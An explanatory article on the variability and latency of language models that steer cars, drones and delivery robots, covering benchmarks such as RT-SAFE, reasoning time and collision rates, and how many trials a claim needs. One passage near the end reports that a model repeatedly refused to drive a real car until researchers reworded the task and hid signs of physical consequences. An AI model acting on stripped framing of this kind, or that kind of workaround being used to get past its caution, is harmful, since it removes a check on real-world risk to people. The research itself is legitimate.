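A provider may update a hosted model without changing its name, and a colleague may edit the prompt or the code that reads the model's answers. Any of these changes creates a different controller rather than adding random scatter, so an average of runs from before and after the change doesn't describe either controller.

Small edits to the test setup can change scores much more than run-to-run variation does. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potamitis, Klein and Arora (2025) repeated every test ten times. They then clarified the prompts and improved the parser, the code that extracts the final answer from the text. The average scores of ten reasoning methods rose by between 8 and 32 points, although the original confidence intervals were no wider than ±2.5 points. They write that the edits also reduced the variance, but the intervals barely narrowed (for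 example, from ±1.6 to ±1.4 for one basic method). Ten repeats with a single setup would have given a precise score without showing how much it depended on the prompts and parser.

Testers can save every version of their own harness so that they can reuse the same one. They can request a dated version of the model if the provider offers one, but otherwise they can only record the model's name and the date. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes recording the prompt, model version, inference settings, tools and permissions before a task starts and keeping them fixed until it ends. To detect an unannounced model update, testers can save some frames with their prompts, send them to the model every day and check whether it still makes each choice as often as before.

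### Prompts, sensors and traffic

Testers can fix the wording and order of a prompt, but their results then apply only to that prompt. If passengers will type their own instructions, testers should try many wordings and average the results. Even with a fixed template, two closed-loop runs will have different inputs once they diverge.

A simulator can repeat camera noise, tyre grip and motor delays from a saved seed. The behaviour of other road users is harder to repeat. If the simulated drivers react to the car, their behaviour changes whenever the car's does. If they follow recorded tracks, they move the same way in every run but may hit the car if it brakes where the recorded car didn't. On a real road, the tester can record the camera frames, measured steering and weather, but must average over repeated runs to account for the rest.

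### Does longer reasoning make a model steadier?

More reasoning might steady a model by giving it room to notice mistakes, or unsettle it by adding random draws. To separate the two effects, it helps to split the error into a consistent part and a random part. For a command u whose correct value is u*,

average squared error = bias² + variance

where the bias is the average command minus u*, and the variance measures the scatter around that average. Suppose the correct command is to steer 20% right. A controller that always steers 10% right has only bias. One that steers 10% in half its runs and 30% in the other half has only variance. Both have the same average squared error.

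In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this split to science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, with at least 30 samples per question for most tests. They tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that led to longer reasoning. Harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so they also compared samples of the same question. Variance again made up a larger share of the error in samples with longer-than-median reasoning, although their accuracy was about the same.

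With a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So allowing a model to reason more doesn't appear to make it less steady, but it is less predictable on runs where it happens to reason for unusually long. This is probably because long reasoning is partly a result of the model repeatedly changing its answer. If so, a harness could slow the vehicle down when a response is unusually long.

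Two critics dispute how much the experiment shows. According to the LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a short argument may justify only a few of the possible answers, while a long one can justify many. The extra variance would then come from the questions, not the models. This objection weakens the claim that longer reasoning causes the variance, but the two are still correlated. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that the main measure is variance as a share of error, so a model that is almost always right can still score high. For example, a controller with a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.10 has a variance share of 33%. One with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.04 has a share of 80%, even though it is steadier and makes fewer errors.

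ReasonBENCH found no sign that more elaborate reasoning reliably reduces variation in scores. Potamitis and colleagues tested eleven ways of organising a model's reasoning. Reflexion, which has the model review its attempts and try again, scored 25 ± 1.1, while a method that explores a tree of ideas one branch at a time scored 25 ± 4.5. The four reasoning models they tested directly averaged between 45.7 and 48.7, with intervals ranging from ±4.3 for DeepSeek R1 to ±12.4 for a large Qwen model. Those intervals cover several tasks, so differences between tasks may account for part of their width. The Llama and Qwen versions named in the paper's text also differ from those in its results table, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than the figure for any one model.

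The mechanisms in these text experiments also apply to control, since a drone's harness may call the same servers and draw tokens in the same way. But the sizes of the effects can't be assumed to match, because a vehicle's errors carry over from one command to the next and can shrink or grow on the way. In an experiment closer to control, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to move toward the minimum of a mathematical function in steps, each starting from the result of the last. The variance share rose as the steps went on, and larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance.

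### How feedback shrinks or amplifies small differences

A simple model shows when small errors in a control loop die out. Let e(t) be a car's distance from the centre of its lane at step t. From one command to the next,

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + noise

where a is the share of the error that remains after each correction, and the noise is a new random error with variance s² at every step. At a = 0.9, each command removes a tenth of the error. Once the variance of e has settled at a value V, one more step must leave it unchanged, so V = a²V + s². This gives

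V = s²/(1 − a²)

The table assumes that the noise has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres per step.

| Share of error that remains (a) | Steady variance | Typical distance from the centre | Steps to halve a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 s² | 6 cm | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 s² | 11 cm | 7 |
| 0.99 | 50 s² | 35 cm | 69 |
| 1 | None: it grows by s² per step | 50 cm after 100 steps, and rising | Never |

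The same language model, with the same random errors, can look precise in one vehicle and erratic in another because the vehicles can differ in a, the factor by which an existing error is multiplied at each step. If a exceeds 1, even a single small error grows. At a = 1.1, an error of 1 centimetre becomes a metre in about 48 steps.

Stronger corrections help only up to a point. If each command removes a fraction k of the error, the fraction left is a = 1 − k, so k = 1 cancels the whole error. At k = 1.9, a is −0.9. Every correction overshoots and the car swings from side to side, with the same variance as at a = 0.9. Above k = 2, the swings grow. Delay makes overshooting more likely because the error has changed by the time the command takes effect.

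Consistent errors grow more than random ones. Suppose a fraction a of the car's offset from the lane centre remains after each command. If every command also pushes the car b centimetres to the right, the car settles b/(1 − a) centimetres right of the centre. A push of 1 centimetre becomes an offset of 10 centimetres at a = 0.9 and 1 metre at a = 0.99, while random errors grow only about 2.3 and 7.1 times. A controller with a small, steady bias can therefore pass every consistency test and still drive along the edge of its lane.

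How consistently a controller performs can depend on the vehicle. In *ManeuverGPT*, Azdam, Doma and Arab (2025) had a GPT model plan J-turns for two simulated cars, always from identical starting states. In a J-turn, a car reverses, spins 180 degrees and drives off forwards. The median error in the final angle was 5.4 degrees for a sedan and 7.0 for a sports coupe, but the standard deviations were 24 and 44 degrees. A typical turn was almost as accurate in the coupe, but the coupe had many more bad failures. In each car's worst attempts, the error was nearly 180 degrees, so the car ended up facing almost the way it had started. Azdam and colleagues attribute the coupe's wider spread of errors to its quicker response, which magnifies small errors in the commands.

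That explanation is plausible, particularly because the model planned each turn in full before the car moved and couldn't correct it midway. But the model received feedback after each attempt and generally improved, so the attempts were not independent trials, and part of the variation in its results reflects learning.

### When a tiny difference decides between braking and passing

Many driving decisions violate the error model's assumption that a small difference in the situation leads to a small difference in the command. Suppose a car behind a slow truck overtakes if it estimates that the next oncoming car is at least 8 seconds away, and otherwise brakes. Its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds. If the true gap is 9 seconds, the car brakes in fewer than one run in a million. If the true gap is 8.1 seconds, it brakes in 31% of runs.

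If the controller brakes in one run and overtakes in another, the car ends up in a different place with different traffic around it, and later corrections won't make the two runs match again. The variation occurs mostly in scenes close to the threshold between two actions, so the more of these scenes a test includes, the more random the controller will look.

Even with all randomness removed from the model, a controller with a single threshold would still brake for one frame and overtake for another that differs by a few pixels. Setting two thresholds would help more. For example, the car might start to overtake only if it estimates the gap to be at least 9 seconds, and then, until it pulls out, give up only if the estimate falls below 8. Its decision would then no longer flip with every small change in the estimate, though the car would miss some safe chances to overtake.

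### What the remedies cost

Remembering the previous plan works in a similar way. The harness puts the last plan in the prompt and asks the model to keep it unless there is a clear reason to change. This is meant to stop the car from repeatedly switching sides in front of a crate. It won't make separate runs more alike, and may make them differ more, because each run sticks to whichever side it happened to choose first. The main danger is that the controller also sticks to its mistakes. If the model reports an obstacle that isn't there, the saved plan can keep the car waiting for it at every later step. The harness should therefore give each plan an expiry time and drop it at once if a new hazard appears.

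Voting draws several answers from the same frame and takes the most common one. If each answer is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, a vote of five is right 84% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time and the wrong answers all agree, the vote is right 32% of the time. Voting makes the model's most likely answer win more often, whether or not it is right. Hägele and colleagues observed the same limit when they averaged the probabilities that o4-mini gave to each answer. Averaging E samples reduced the variance to about 1/E of its original value but didn't change the bias.

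Voting over whole runs is impractical for actions in the world because a system usually can't return to an earlier state and try again. A harness can still collect votes on a single decision before the vehicle acts on it. In ReasonBENCH, voting over several chains of reasoning raised the average score from 8 to 15 and narrowed the interval from ±1.6 to ±1.2, but cost about seven times as much. Voting also takes time, because even if the calls run in parallel, the vehicle has to wait for the slowest. If each of five answers independently has a 90% chance of arriving in time, all five do so only 59% of the time. Counting only the first three answers would save time but would favour short reasoning.

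Lowering the temperature takes no extra computation and works well when the model's most likely choice is right. When that choice is wrong, an error that happened some of the time will happen every time. For example, a robot that chooses the wrong door in 60% of runs would choose it in every run at zero temperature, apart from rounding effects. A consistent error is easier to find in testing, but only if the tests include that door.

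A conventional controller underneath the model limits how much errors grow. If it makes 20 corrections between two commands from the model, and each leaves 90% of the error, 12% remains when the next command arrives. But the controller can't correct a wrong decision by the model, such as choosing the wrong lane.

Software can also check a command before it takes effect. Azdam and colleagues used a second language model to check the parameters of each turn and a third to expand the user's request. This setup kept the error below 7 degrees in 76% of attempts, compared with 52% for a single model, but the comparison doesn't separate the checker's effect from the third model's. Mandl and colleagues recommend fixed rules for such checks, so that the conditions for accepting an output stay the same even when the output varies. For a car approaching a crate, a rule could accept a path on either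 side as long as it leaves a metre of clearance. Their proposal is conceptual and concerns software development, where a rejected change can wait. When a check rejects a command for a moving car, the car needs a safe fallback that works from its current speed and position.

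## How thinking time causes collisions

A controller can make the same sensible choice in every run and still cause collisions, because the scene changes while the model thinks. Something may hit the machine before the model answers, or the command may be out of date by the time it arrives. For example, the gap that the model chose may have closed, or a pedestrian may have stepped into a path that was clear in the camera frame.

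### How far things move during a delay

A machine moving at a steady speed v travels a distance of v × L before its next command takes effect, where L is the latency.

| Latency | Walking pace (1.4 m/s) | City driving (50 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.14 m | 1.4 m |
| 1 s | 1.4 m | 14 m |
| 5 s | 7 m | 69 m |
| 30 s | 42 m | 417 m |

Stopping a robot while its model thinks removes only part of the risk, because other road users keep moving. In five seconds, a cyclist approaching at 5 metres per second comes 25 metres closer. Ramabadran and colleagues let their Corolla keep moving while the model thought, so both the car's own movement and that of other road users could lead to a collision during the delay.

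Even very short delays matter for precise work. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested robot-trained models on four simulated tasks with moving targets, such as putting a bowl on a moving plate. On one task, a 100-millisecond delay reduced the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5%, although the target moved only one centimetre in that time. On another, the success rate fell only from 86.5% to 74.0%.

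With a fast model, the rest of the system can account for half of the latency. On the robot described in *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026), the model took about 62 milliseconds, while the camera, the image transfer and the robot's response added about 66. These delays hardly matter if a language model reasons for five seconds, though a slow network connection can still matter.

### Why variable latency is harder to plan for

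A harness can allow for a constant delay. If a robot moves at 1.4 metres per second and every answer takes 3 seconds, the model can plan from a point 4.2 metres ahead. If half the answers take 1 second and half take 5, the average is still 3 seconds, but every command takes effect 2.8 metres from the expected place. At 50 km/h, the error is 28 metres. In general, the error is v × (L − L̂), where v is the speed, L is the actual latency and L̂ is the latency that the plan assumed.

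The harness could hold back quick answers until 5 seconds have passed. That makes the delay constant, but as long as the slowest answer.

A system with a low median latency can still make a few very slow calls. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) describes a driving system that skips the model on about 71% of steps. With one driving model, the median latency fell from 171 to 107 milliseconds, but the mean rose from 139 to 155 because occasional calls to a vision-language model took much longer. Testers should report the latency of the slowest few percent of answers as well as the median.

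### RT-SAFE: the same routes with and without a pause

A static evaluation pauses the simulated world while the model thinks, whereas in a real-time evaluation the world keeps moving. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) does the latter for driving by measuring how long the model took and then advancing the simulator by the same amount. Another method is to let the simulator run during the model call.

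Xu and colleagues took the second approach in RT-SAFE, which has 36 delivery routes across five simulated cities. Eight models controlled the robot: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Grok 4.6 and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling. At each step, the model chooses one of the 16 moves, turns and waits. The simulator starts just before the call and pauses once the harness has processed the full answer. The robot stands still during the call, so if the answer takes 30 seconds, pedestrians have that long to walk into it. The robot then carries out the action, and the cycle repeats.

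The simulator registers a collision when its count of contacts with people, objects, buildings or vehicles goes up. It also records whether the collision happened while the model was thinking or while the robot was acting. A collision with a vehicle ends the run, but most other collisions don't. A run counts as safe only if the robot arrives without a collision, a traffic violation or contact with a hazard (something to trip over, oil or water).

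The researchers compared the two modes on the hard version of every route, which has the most pedestrians and traffic. Each mode had 288 runs, one for each combination of model and route.

| | Static | Real-time |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Completed safely | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per run | 3.31 | 40.68 |
| Collisions while the model was thinking | 0 | 34.31 |
| Collisions while the robot was acting | 3.31 | 6.38 |
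| Decisions per run | 46.4 | 59.7 |
| Runs ended by a vehicle | 25 | 17 |

Collisions rose twelvefold, but completion barely changed because a robot that someone bumps into can usually carry on. Collisions while the robot was thinking account for 92% of the increase. The other 8% came from collisions while it was acting, and stale commands can explain at most that share. Part of that 8% reflects the larger number of actions, though collisions per decision also rose by about half. Collisions with vehicles, the most serious kind, didn't increase.

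### Why the ranking of models changed

| Model | Seconds per decision | Collisions, static | Collisions, real-time | Seconds of thinking per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable | 5.8 | 3.28 | 18.94 | 24 |
| Sonnet | 5.2 | 4.53 | 20.89 | 24 |
| Astra | 7.7 | 2.53 | 29.81 | 20 |
| Gemini | 12.6 | 2.83 | 33.03 | 32 |
| Inkling | 31.2 | 1.22 | 36.64 | 40 |
| Sol | 10.2 | 5.42 | 36.78 | 25 |
| DeepSeek | 42.8 | 4.00 | 71.03 | 39 |
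| Grok | 38.2 | 2.69 | 78.36 | 36 |

Inkling had the fewest collisions in static mode but came fifth in real time. Grok fell from third to last, and Sonnet rose from seventh to second. The rank correlation between the two modes was −0.05, so a model's static rank did not predict its real-time rank.

The real-time ranking appears to mostly reflect how long the robot stood in a crowd while the model was thinking. That was about 43 minutes per run with Grok and less than five with Sonnet. The number of collisions during thinking varied sixfold across the models, from 12 to 73 per run, but the rate varied only twofold, with one collision every 20 to 40 seconds of thinking. The rates are in the last column and were calculated from the published averages.

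### When more reasoning makes a robot less safe

Xu and colleagues also ran each model at three levels of reasoning effort on the hard routes in real time. Average collisions per run rose from 40.7 at the default setting to 62.0 at the highest. Collisions while the robot was acting fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9, but collisions while the model was thinking rose from 34.3 to 56.1.

Sonnet is the clearest example of how better decisions can lead to worse safety. From its lowest to its highest setting, collisions while acting fell from 24.3 to 1.8 per run, and completion rose from 86% to 97%. But the time per decision rose from 3.5 to 24 seconds, and collisions while thinking rose from 13.9 to 44.7 per run.

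The trade-off fits a simple formula. If a run has D decisions, each with latency L, then

collisions = D × (rL + m)

where r is the number of collisions per second of thinking and m the number per action. In RT-SAFE, r is about 1/30 and m about 0.11. Even if extra reasoning prevented every collision during movement, it would make up for only about three more seconds of thinking per decision, unless it also reduced the number of decisions. At its highest setting, Fable took 46 seconds longer per decision than at its default and advanced only 11% further with each one.

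No model had its fewest collisions at the highest reasoning setting. Five had their fewest at the lowest setting and three at the middle one, so some reasoning can reduce collisions despite the delay. More reasoning doesn't always improve the moves themselves. Astra's collisions while acting rose from 3.3 at the lowest setting to 17.0 at the highest.

Vehicle collisions, however, became less common with more reasoning. They ended 26 of 288 runs at the lowest settings, 17 at the defaults and 14 at the highest. Inkling had fewer collisions overall at its lowest setting than at its default, but vehicles ended seven of its 36 runs at the lowest setting and only two at the default. The counts are small, so chance could explain much of the trend. Still, the totals don't show that less reasoning is safer for an operator who cares more about being hit by a car than about being bumped by pedestrians.

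### How far to trust the RT-SAFE numbers

The two modes also used different prompts. The real-time prompt included a warning that the world keeps moving and that longer moves increase exposure, while the static prompt included a statement that reasoning time carried no penalty. In real time, the share of four-metre moves fell from 32.7% to 15.2%, so the models needed more decisions and the robot spent more time standing still. The extra decisions can't explain most of the result, because at the same latency there would still have been about 27 collisions during thinking with 46.4 decisions per run instead of 59.7. The cause of the smaller rise in collisions while acting is less clear, because the prompt directly affected which actions the models chose.

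Repeated contacts probably inflate the counts more. According to the paper's appendix, one jump in the contact counter can add several collisions, and a pedestrian who keeps pressing against the robot can add more. No minimum time has to pass between counts, so 34 collisions may involve fewer than 34 people. The inflation is probably worse in real time, because the robot can't move away during a long call. The pedestrians also follow scripts, whereas most real people would walk around a robot that stands still.

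Safe completion avoids this problem because a run with one collision and a run with fifty both count as unsafe. It fell from 57 runs in static mode to 2 in real time. Hazards alone would make most runs unsafe in both modes, averaging 1.35 per run in static mode and 1.79 in real time. If they occurred at random, that increase would lower the share of runs without hazards from about 26% to 17%, a much smaller drop than the one observed. There is therefore strong evidence that a moving world makes these agents much less safe, but the factor of twelve depends on how this simulator counts contacts.

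Averaged over three levels of difficulty, latency explains 78% of the variation in collisions across models, and latency multiplied by the number of decisions explains 93%. Both figures are uncertain because each rests on eight points, two of which, Grok and DeepSeek, lie far from the rest. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 78% runs from 23% to 96%. The models also ran through different services, so their latencies partly reflect the servers. The effort test is better evidence because it compares each model with itself.

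Xu and colleagues ran four models on eight hard routes with three random seeds to check how stable the results were. The seeds changed the pedestrians and traffic, and the models also generated new answers, so the spread in the results reflects both.

| Model | Average collisions per run | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 21.9 | 2.2 |
| Gemini | 28.5 | 2.7 |
| Inkling | 32.9 | 10.4 |
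| DeepSeek | 55.1 | 19.3 |

Standard deviations calculated from three values are very uncertain, but these are large enough to cast doubt on small differences between models, such as that between Inkling's 36.64 and Sol's 36.78 in the main test. Fable had more collisions on the easy routes (25.4 per run) than on the hard ones (18.9), although the hard routes have all the same pedestrians and vehicles plus many more. The results also depend on which routes are used, as Sol averaged 21.9 collisions on these eight and 36.8 on all 36.

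### Fewer, longer moves

If a robot stands in traffic while it makes each decision, the simplest way to shorten that time is to have it make fewer decisions. A 100-metre route takes 100 decisions if the robot moves one metre at a time and 25 if it moves four. At 5 seconds per decision, it would stand in traffic for 500 seconds in the first case and 125 in the second.

Inkling behaved this way. Across all three difficulty levels, it averaged 26 seconds per decision, four times as long as Astra, but the two had nearly the same number of collisions (21.9 and 22.4 per run). Inkling made 38.5 decisions per run, compared with 51.7 for Astra, and 41% of its actions were four-metre moves. On the hard routes, it also had the fewest collisions while moving. However, this is only one model, and no test forced the others to take longer moves. A longer move also relies on the same frame for longer, which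 would be more dangerous at driving speeds than on a pavement.

### Training with the delay

Xu and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, inside RT-SAFE. The example runs came from a planning program with full information about the simulation, including how fast each pedestrian walked. The model learned from these runs and from recordings of its own attempts, with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions and time taken. Every decision took exactly 3 seconds.

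On 16 routes in two unfamiliar cities, each run with two seeds, training raised completion from 25% to 87.5% and cut collisions from 17.8 to 2.0 per 100 metres of progress. The delay per decision was the same before and after training, so the improvement must come from better choices. The model advanced 2.94 metres per decision instead of 0.62, so there were fewer thinking delays per metre. The test used the easy condition, the same simulator and the same delay as the training, so it doesn't show how the model would perform with variable latency or real pedestrians.

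A version that only imitated the planning program completed 87.5% of runs when it chose actions at random according to their probabilities, but 34.4% when it always took the most likely action. At some crossings it gave waiting a slightly higher probability than walking, so without randomness it waited forever.

### Planning ahead, with a fast layer in charge

A language model can also plan in advance and leave the final decision to something faster, which is called latency-decoupled planning. In *Steins; Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026), a language model chose among several predicted futures for a car on a simulated motorway. The chosen plan comes with an expiry time, a fallback action and conditions that software can check. For example, the plan might hold only while the car ahead is at least 12 metres away, and end at once if a collision is less than 2 seconds away. The system checks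 these conditions at every step, and if one fails, it uses the fallback and requests a new plan.

They measure the benefit as effective lag, the time taken by the model calls minus the time that the plan covers. It fell from 3.07 seconds with one-second plans to about zero with four-second plans. The drop comes mostly from subtracting a longer plan, since the calls took about 4 seconds in both cases. It shows that a plan can last until the next one is ready, but not that the car drives more safely. With 12-second plans, average speed fell from 73 to 50 km/h. Each setting had only ten runs of 20 steps. No car crashed at any plan length, or when the language model chose every action directly, so the experiment doesn't show which design is safest.

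*Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports on a real delivery robot that drives on pavements. A fast planner proposes possible paths five times a second, and a vision-language model takes 1.5 to 3 seconds to pick one. By then the robot has moved, so the system finds the new path most similar to the model's choice and gives it a bonus. The bonus shrinks with the choice's age, t, in proportion to exp(−t/τ), where τ is usually 3 to 5 seconds. If τ is 4 seconds, the bonus falls to 61% of its full value after 2 seconds and 14% after 8 seconds.

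A human supervisor took over whenever the robot was about to do something unsafe. This happened 3.49 times per 100 metres with the planner alone and 8.15 times when the robot followed the model's last choice until the next one arrived, so following stale choices was worse than not using the model. The gap was much smaller per minute (0.99 takeovers against 1.19) because the robot covered less ground per minute when it followed stale choices. Combining the planner and the model worked best on both measures, with 0.87 takeovers per 100 metres and 0.24 per minute. The tests covered five routes, and the supervisor decided what counted as unsafe.

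The fast layer can also learn to use outdated reasoning. *TIC-VLA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave its fast layer two extra inputs, the age of the latest reasoning and how far the robot had moved since, and trained it with random delays of up to 10 seconds. In 85 simulated runs among pedestrians, the robot reached the goal 47 times and collided in 24 runs. A version that waited for each answer reached the goal 28 times and collided in 35 runs. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* describes similar training for a driving model whose fast part needs 32 milliseconds per step.

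With such a layer, reasoning time adds much less risk. When Huang and colleagues turned reasoning off, the slow model updated eight times as often, but the robot reached the goal only 34 times. The number of runs with collisions fell from 24 to 22, too small a difference to mean much. In RT-SAFE, by contrast, nothing steers the robot while the model thinks, so every extra second raises the risk of a collision.

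Robot-trained models often produce several actions per call so that the robot can keep acting during the delay. If each call yields n actions and takes m steps, the first m actions are out of date on arrival, and the remaining n − m must last until the next call finishes. So n must be at least 2m. *DynamicVLA* (2026) reports that with n = 20, success stayed stable under moderate extra delay and dropped once the robot ran out of actions, as expected. The robot can also request new actions as often as possible. Under Wen and colleagues' timing rules, with 50-millisecond steps and a 100-millisecond latency, this reduces the average age of the observation behind each action from 200 to 125 milliseconds but requires 3.5 times as many calls.

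### Faster models and moving targets

Park and colleagues tested how well drones could reach targets that stood still and targets that moved. Combining their task types gives these success rates:

| Model | Seconds per step | Still targets | Moving targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.5 | 77.5% | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 | 52.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 2.0 | 55.0% | 60.0% |
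| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 46.3% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.0 | 52.5% | 26.3% |
| Fine-tuned 2B model | 0.6 | 35.0% | 27.5% |

Among the first four models, the faster a model was, the better it did on moving targets relative to still ones. GPT-5 did worst of the four on still targets but best on moving ones. Qwen was faster than all four but lost half of its success when the target moved, so speed evidently helps only a model that can also follow a target.

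The targets moved at only 0.3 metres per second outdoors, but latency also lowers the drone's average speed. Each step covers at most 3 metres in 2.5 seconds. If the drone hovers between steps, it averages 0.5 metres per second with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.77 with GPT-5. The drone would then need 55 seconds with Gemini, or 23 with GPT-5, to gain 11 metres on a target flying straight away from it.

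The contrast was greater on real drones, where video and command links added delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached a still target in nine of ten flights and a moving one in none of ten. The fine-tuned 2B model reached the still target in six flights and the moving one in five. Park and colleagues attribute this to latency, which is plausible, but the real drone's camera also had a much narrower view than the simulated one (56 degrees instead of 90), so a target could leave the frame sooner. Park and colleagues also set reasoning to the lowest level each provider allowed, because the drone could lose a moving target during a single long call. The drone results therefore don't show how the same models would fly with more reasoning.

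Making a model faster can make its movements worse. In *The Speedup Paradox* (2026), a model controlling a robot arm produced actions sooner, but of lower quality, when it spent fewer steps refining them. This helped with objects on a conveyor belt, where speed mattered more, but with stationary objects the gripper wavered more and the whole task took longer. A fast graphics card doesn't remove the delay. *DEFLECT* (2026) reports that a widely used robot model takes 57 milliseconds on one, which is two control steps at 30 steps a second.

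## What a handful of runs can show

Many of the results so far come from small tests. In the real drone flights by Park and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached a still target in nine of ten flights and a moving target in none of ten. Repeating the flights would probably give different counts, even with the same drone, model and targets. How much the counts can vary depends on the number of runs and on whether the runs are independent.

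### The range around a success rate

A controller has some true success rate p in a given test, which only an endless series of runs would reveal. A tester who sees k successes in n runs estimates it as p̂ = k/n. A 95% confidence interval is a range around this estimate, computed by a rule that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The Wilson interval is a good rule for success rates. It contains every value of p that lies within z standard deviations of the observed rate, where the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n) and z is 1.96 for 95%. Solving for p gives the two ends:

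[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

With a fixed number of runs, the interval depends only on the number of successes. Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as MDP Designers*, had language models write training programs for simulated robots, ran each method ten times per task, and printed the interval for every possible count. Some of them are:

| Successes in ten runs | 95% interval |
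|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 28% |
| 1 | 2% to 40% |
| 4 | 17% to 69% |
| 5 | 24% to 76% |
| 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 10 | 72% to 100% |

With ten successes out of ten, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the lower end of the interval simplifies to n/(n + z²), which is 10/13.84, or 72%. A controller that fails more than a quarter of the time could therefore plausibly produce a perfect record. Likewise, ten runs without a collision don't rule out a collision in more than a quarter of runs. With five successes out of ten, the interval runs from 24% to 76%.

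Many people use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which fails near 0 and 1. After ten successes out of ten, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%. After nine, it gives 71% to 109%. It fails there because it estimates the spread from the sample, and a small sample of a very good controller's runs often contains no failures. If the true rate is 90%, ten runs produce ten successes 35% of the time, and the interval then misses the true rate. The simple formula's "95%" interval covers the true rate in only 65% of ten-run experiments at that true rate, compared with 93% for Wilson's.

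Ten runs can be enough to show a large difference. The drone succeeded with nine of ten still targets and none of ten moving ones, and the confidence intervals for those results, 60% to 98% and 0% to 28%, don't overlap. Smaller differences are harder to establish. On a task where a simulated humanoid had to learn to walk, the system built by Je-Gal and colleagues succeeded in four of ten trials and OpenAI's coding agent Codex in one. If the two were equally good, a gap that large would still appear about 30% of the time.

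### How many runs separate 60% from 70%

Suppose one controller has a true success rate of 60% and another has 70%, a difference most operators would care about. If each is run ten times, the worse controller will have more successes 24% of the time and the same number 17% of the time.

A tester chooses two probabilities before calculating how many runs are enough. The significance level is the chance of declaring a difference between two equally good controllers, usually 5%. The power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, usually 80%. If both controllers succeeded 65% of the time and each completed n runs, the gap between their observed success rates would have a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35/n), or 0.675/√n. At the 5% level, the tester declares a difference when the gap exceeds 1.96 times this value.

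With true rates of 60% and 70%, the observed gap has a standard deviation of √((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)/n), or 0.671/√n, around an average of 0.10. It clears the threshold 80% of the time if the threshold lies 0.84 standard deviations below that average. The two conditions together give

1.96 × 0.675/√n + 0.84 × 0.671/√n = 0.10

so √n is about 18.9, and each controller needs about 356 independent trials. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number:

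| True success rates | Independent trials per controller |
|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 32 |
| 60% and 80% | 82 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,471 |

Testing both controllers on the same scenarios can reduce the number of runs needed, but few published tests of language models include nearly enough. In *XMind* (Guo, Dai and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra chose lane changes and speeds for a car on a simulated motorway. In each of three traffic settings, the share of runs without a collision was about 6.7 percentage points higher when the model had a memory of past dangerous situations than when it used RESPOND, an earlier memory method. The averages were 89% and 82%, a difference that takes about 440 runs per method to detect reliably.

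Guo and colleagues describe three rounds of 30 runs in each of three settings, which would make 270 runs per method. If these runs were independent, a lead this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But every success rate in their main comparison is a multiple of 1/30, which would be an odd coincidence with 90 runs per setting. If the rates come from 30 runs per setting, the lead is two runs in each setting, and a lead that large would arise by chance about 20% of the time.

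### DrivingBench: eleven attempts, four trials

The Corolla test is probably the best-known case of a language model driving a real car, and its sample is tiny. Ramabadran and colleagues laid out a 127-metre lane between cones in an empty car park. The lane had one left turn, two right turns and some gentle bends, and ended in a parking zone marked by blue cones. Each model had the three tools described earlier, for observing, moving and braking. A safety driver sat with a foot over the brake and ended an attempt when the car left the course or was about to hit something. During development, Astra often refused to drive a real car until the researchers reworded the task and removed most signs of physical consequences from the tools' output.

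Progress is the furthest point along the centre of the lane that the car reached while staying within four metres of it.

| Model | Agent software | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Typical wait before a motion command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 49% | 100% | – | 4.9 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 s |
| Grok 4.6 | Cursor | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 s |
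| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 s |

Astra reached the finish zone 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command, on a course that the researchers expect a person to drive in well under a minute. The safety driver ended the other ten attempts by braking, and the car never hit anything.

Eight of those ten attempts ended at the first turn. The models detected both lines of cones but placed the lane on the wrong side of the first diagonal line. Sol assumed that a cone's colour showed which edge it marked. Astra and Fable each got past this turn once, then failed about halfway round, where the lane bends right. Astra had sped up on the straight and commanded full right steering too late. Fable commanded only 30% steering, based on a camera frame that was 20 seconds old. The car's minimum turning radius is about 16 metres.

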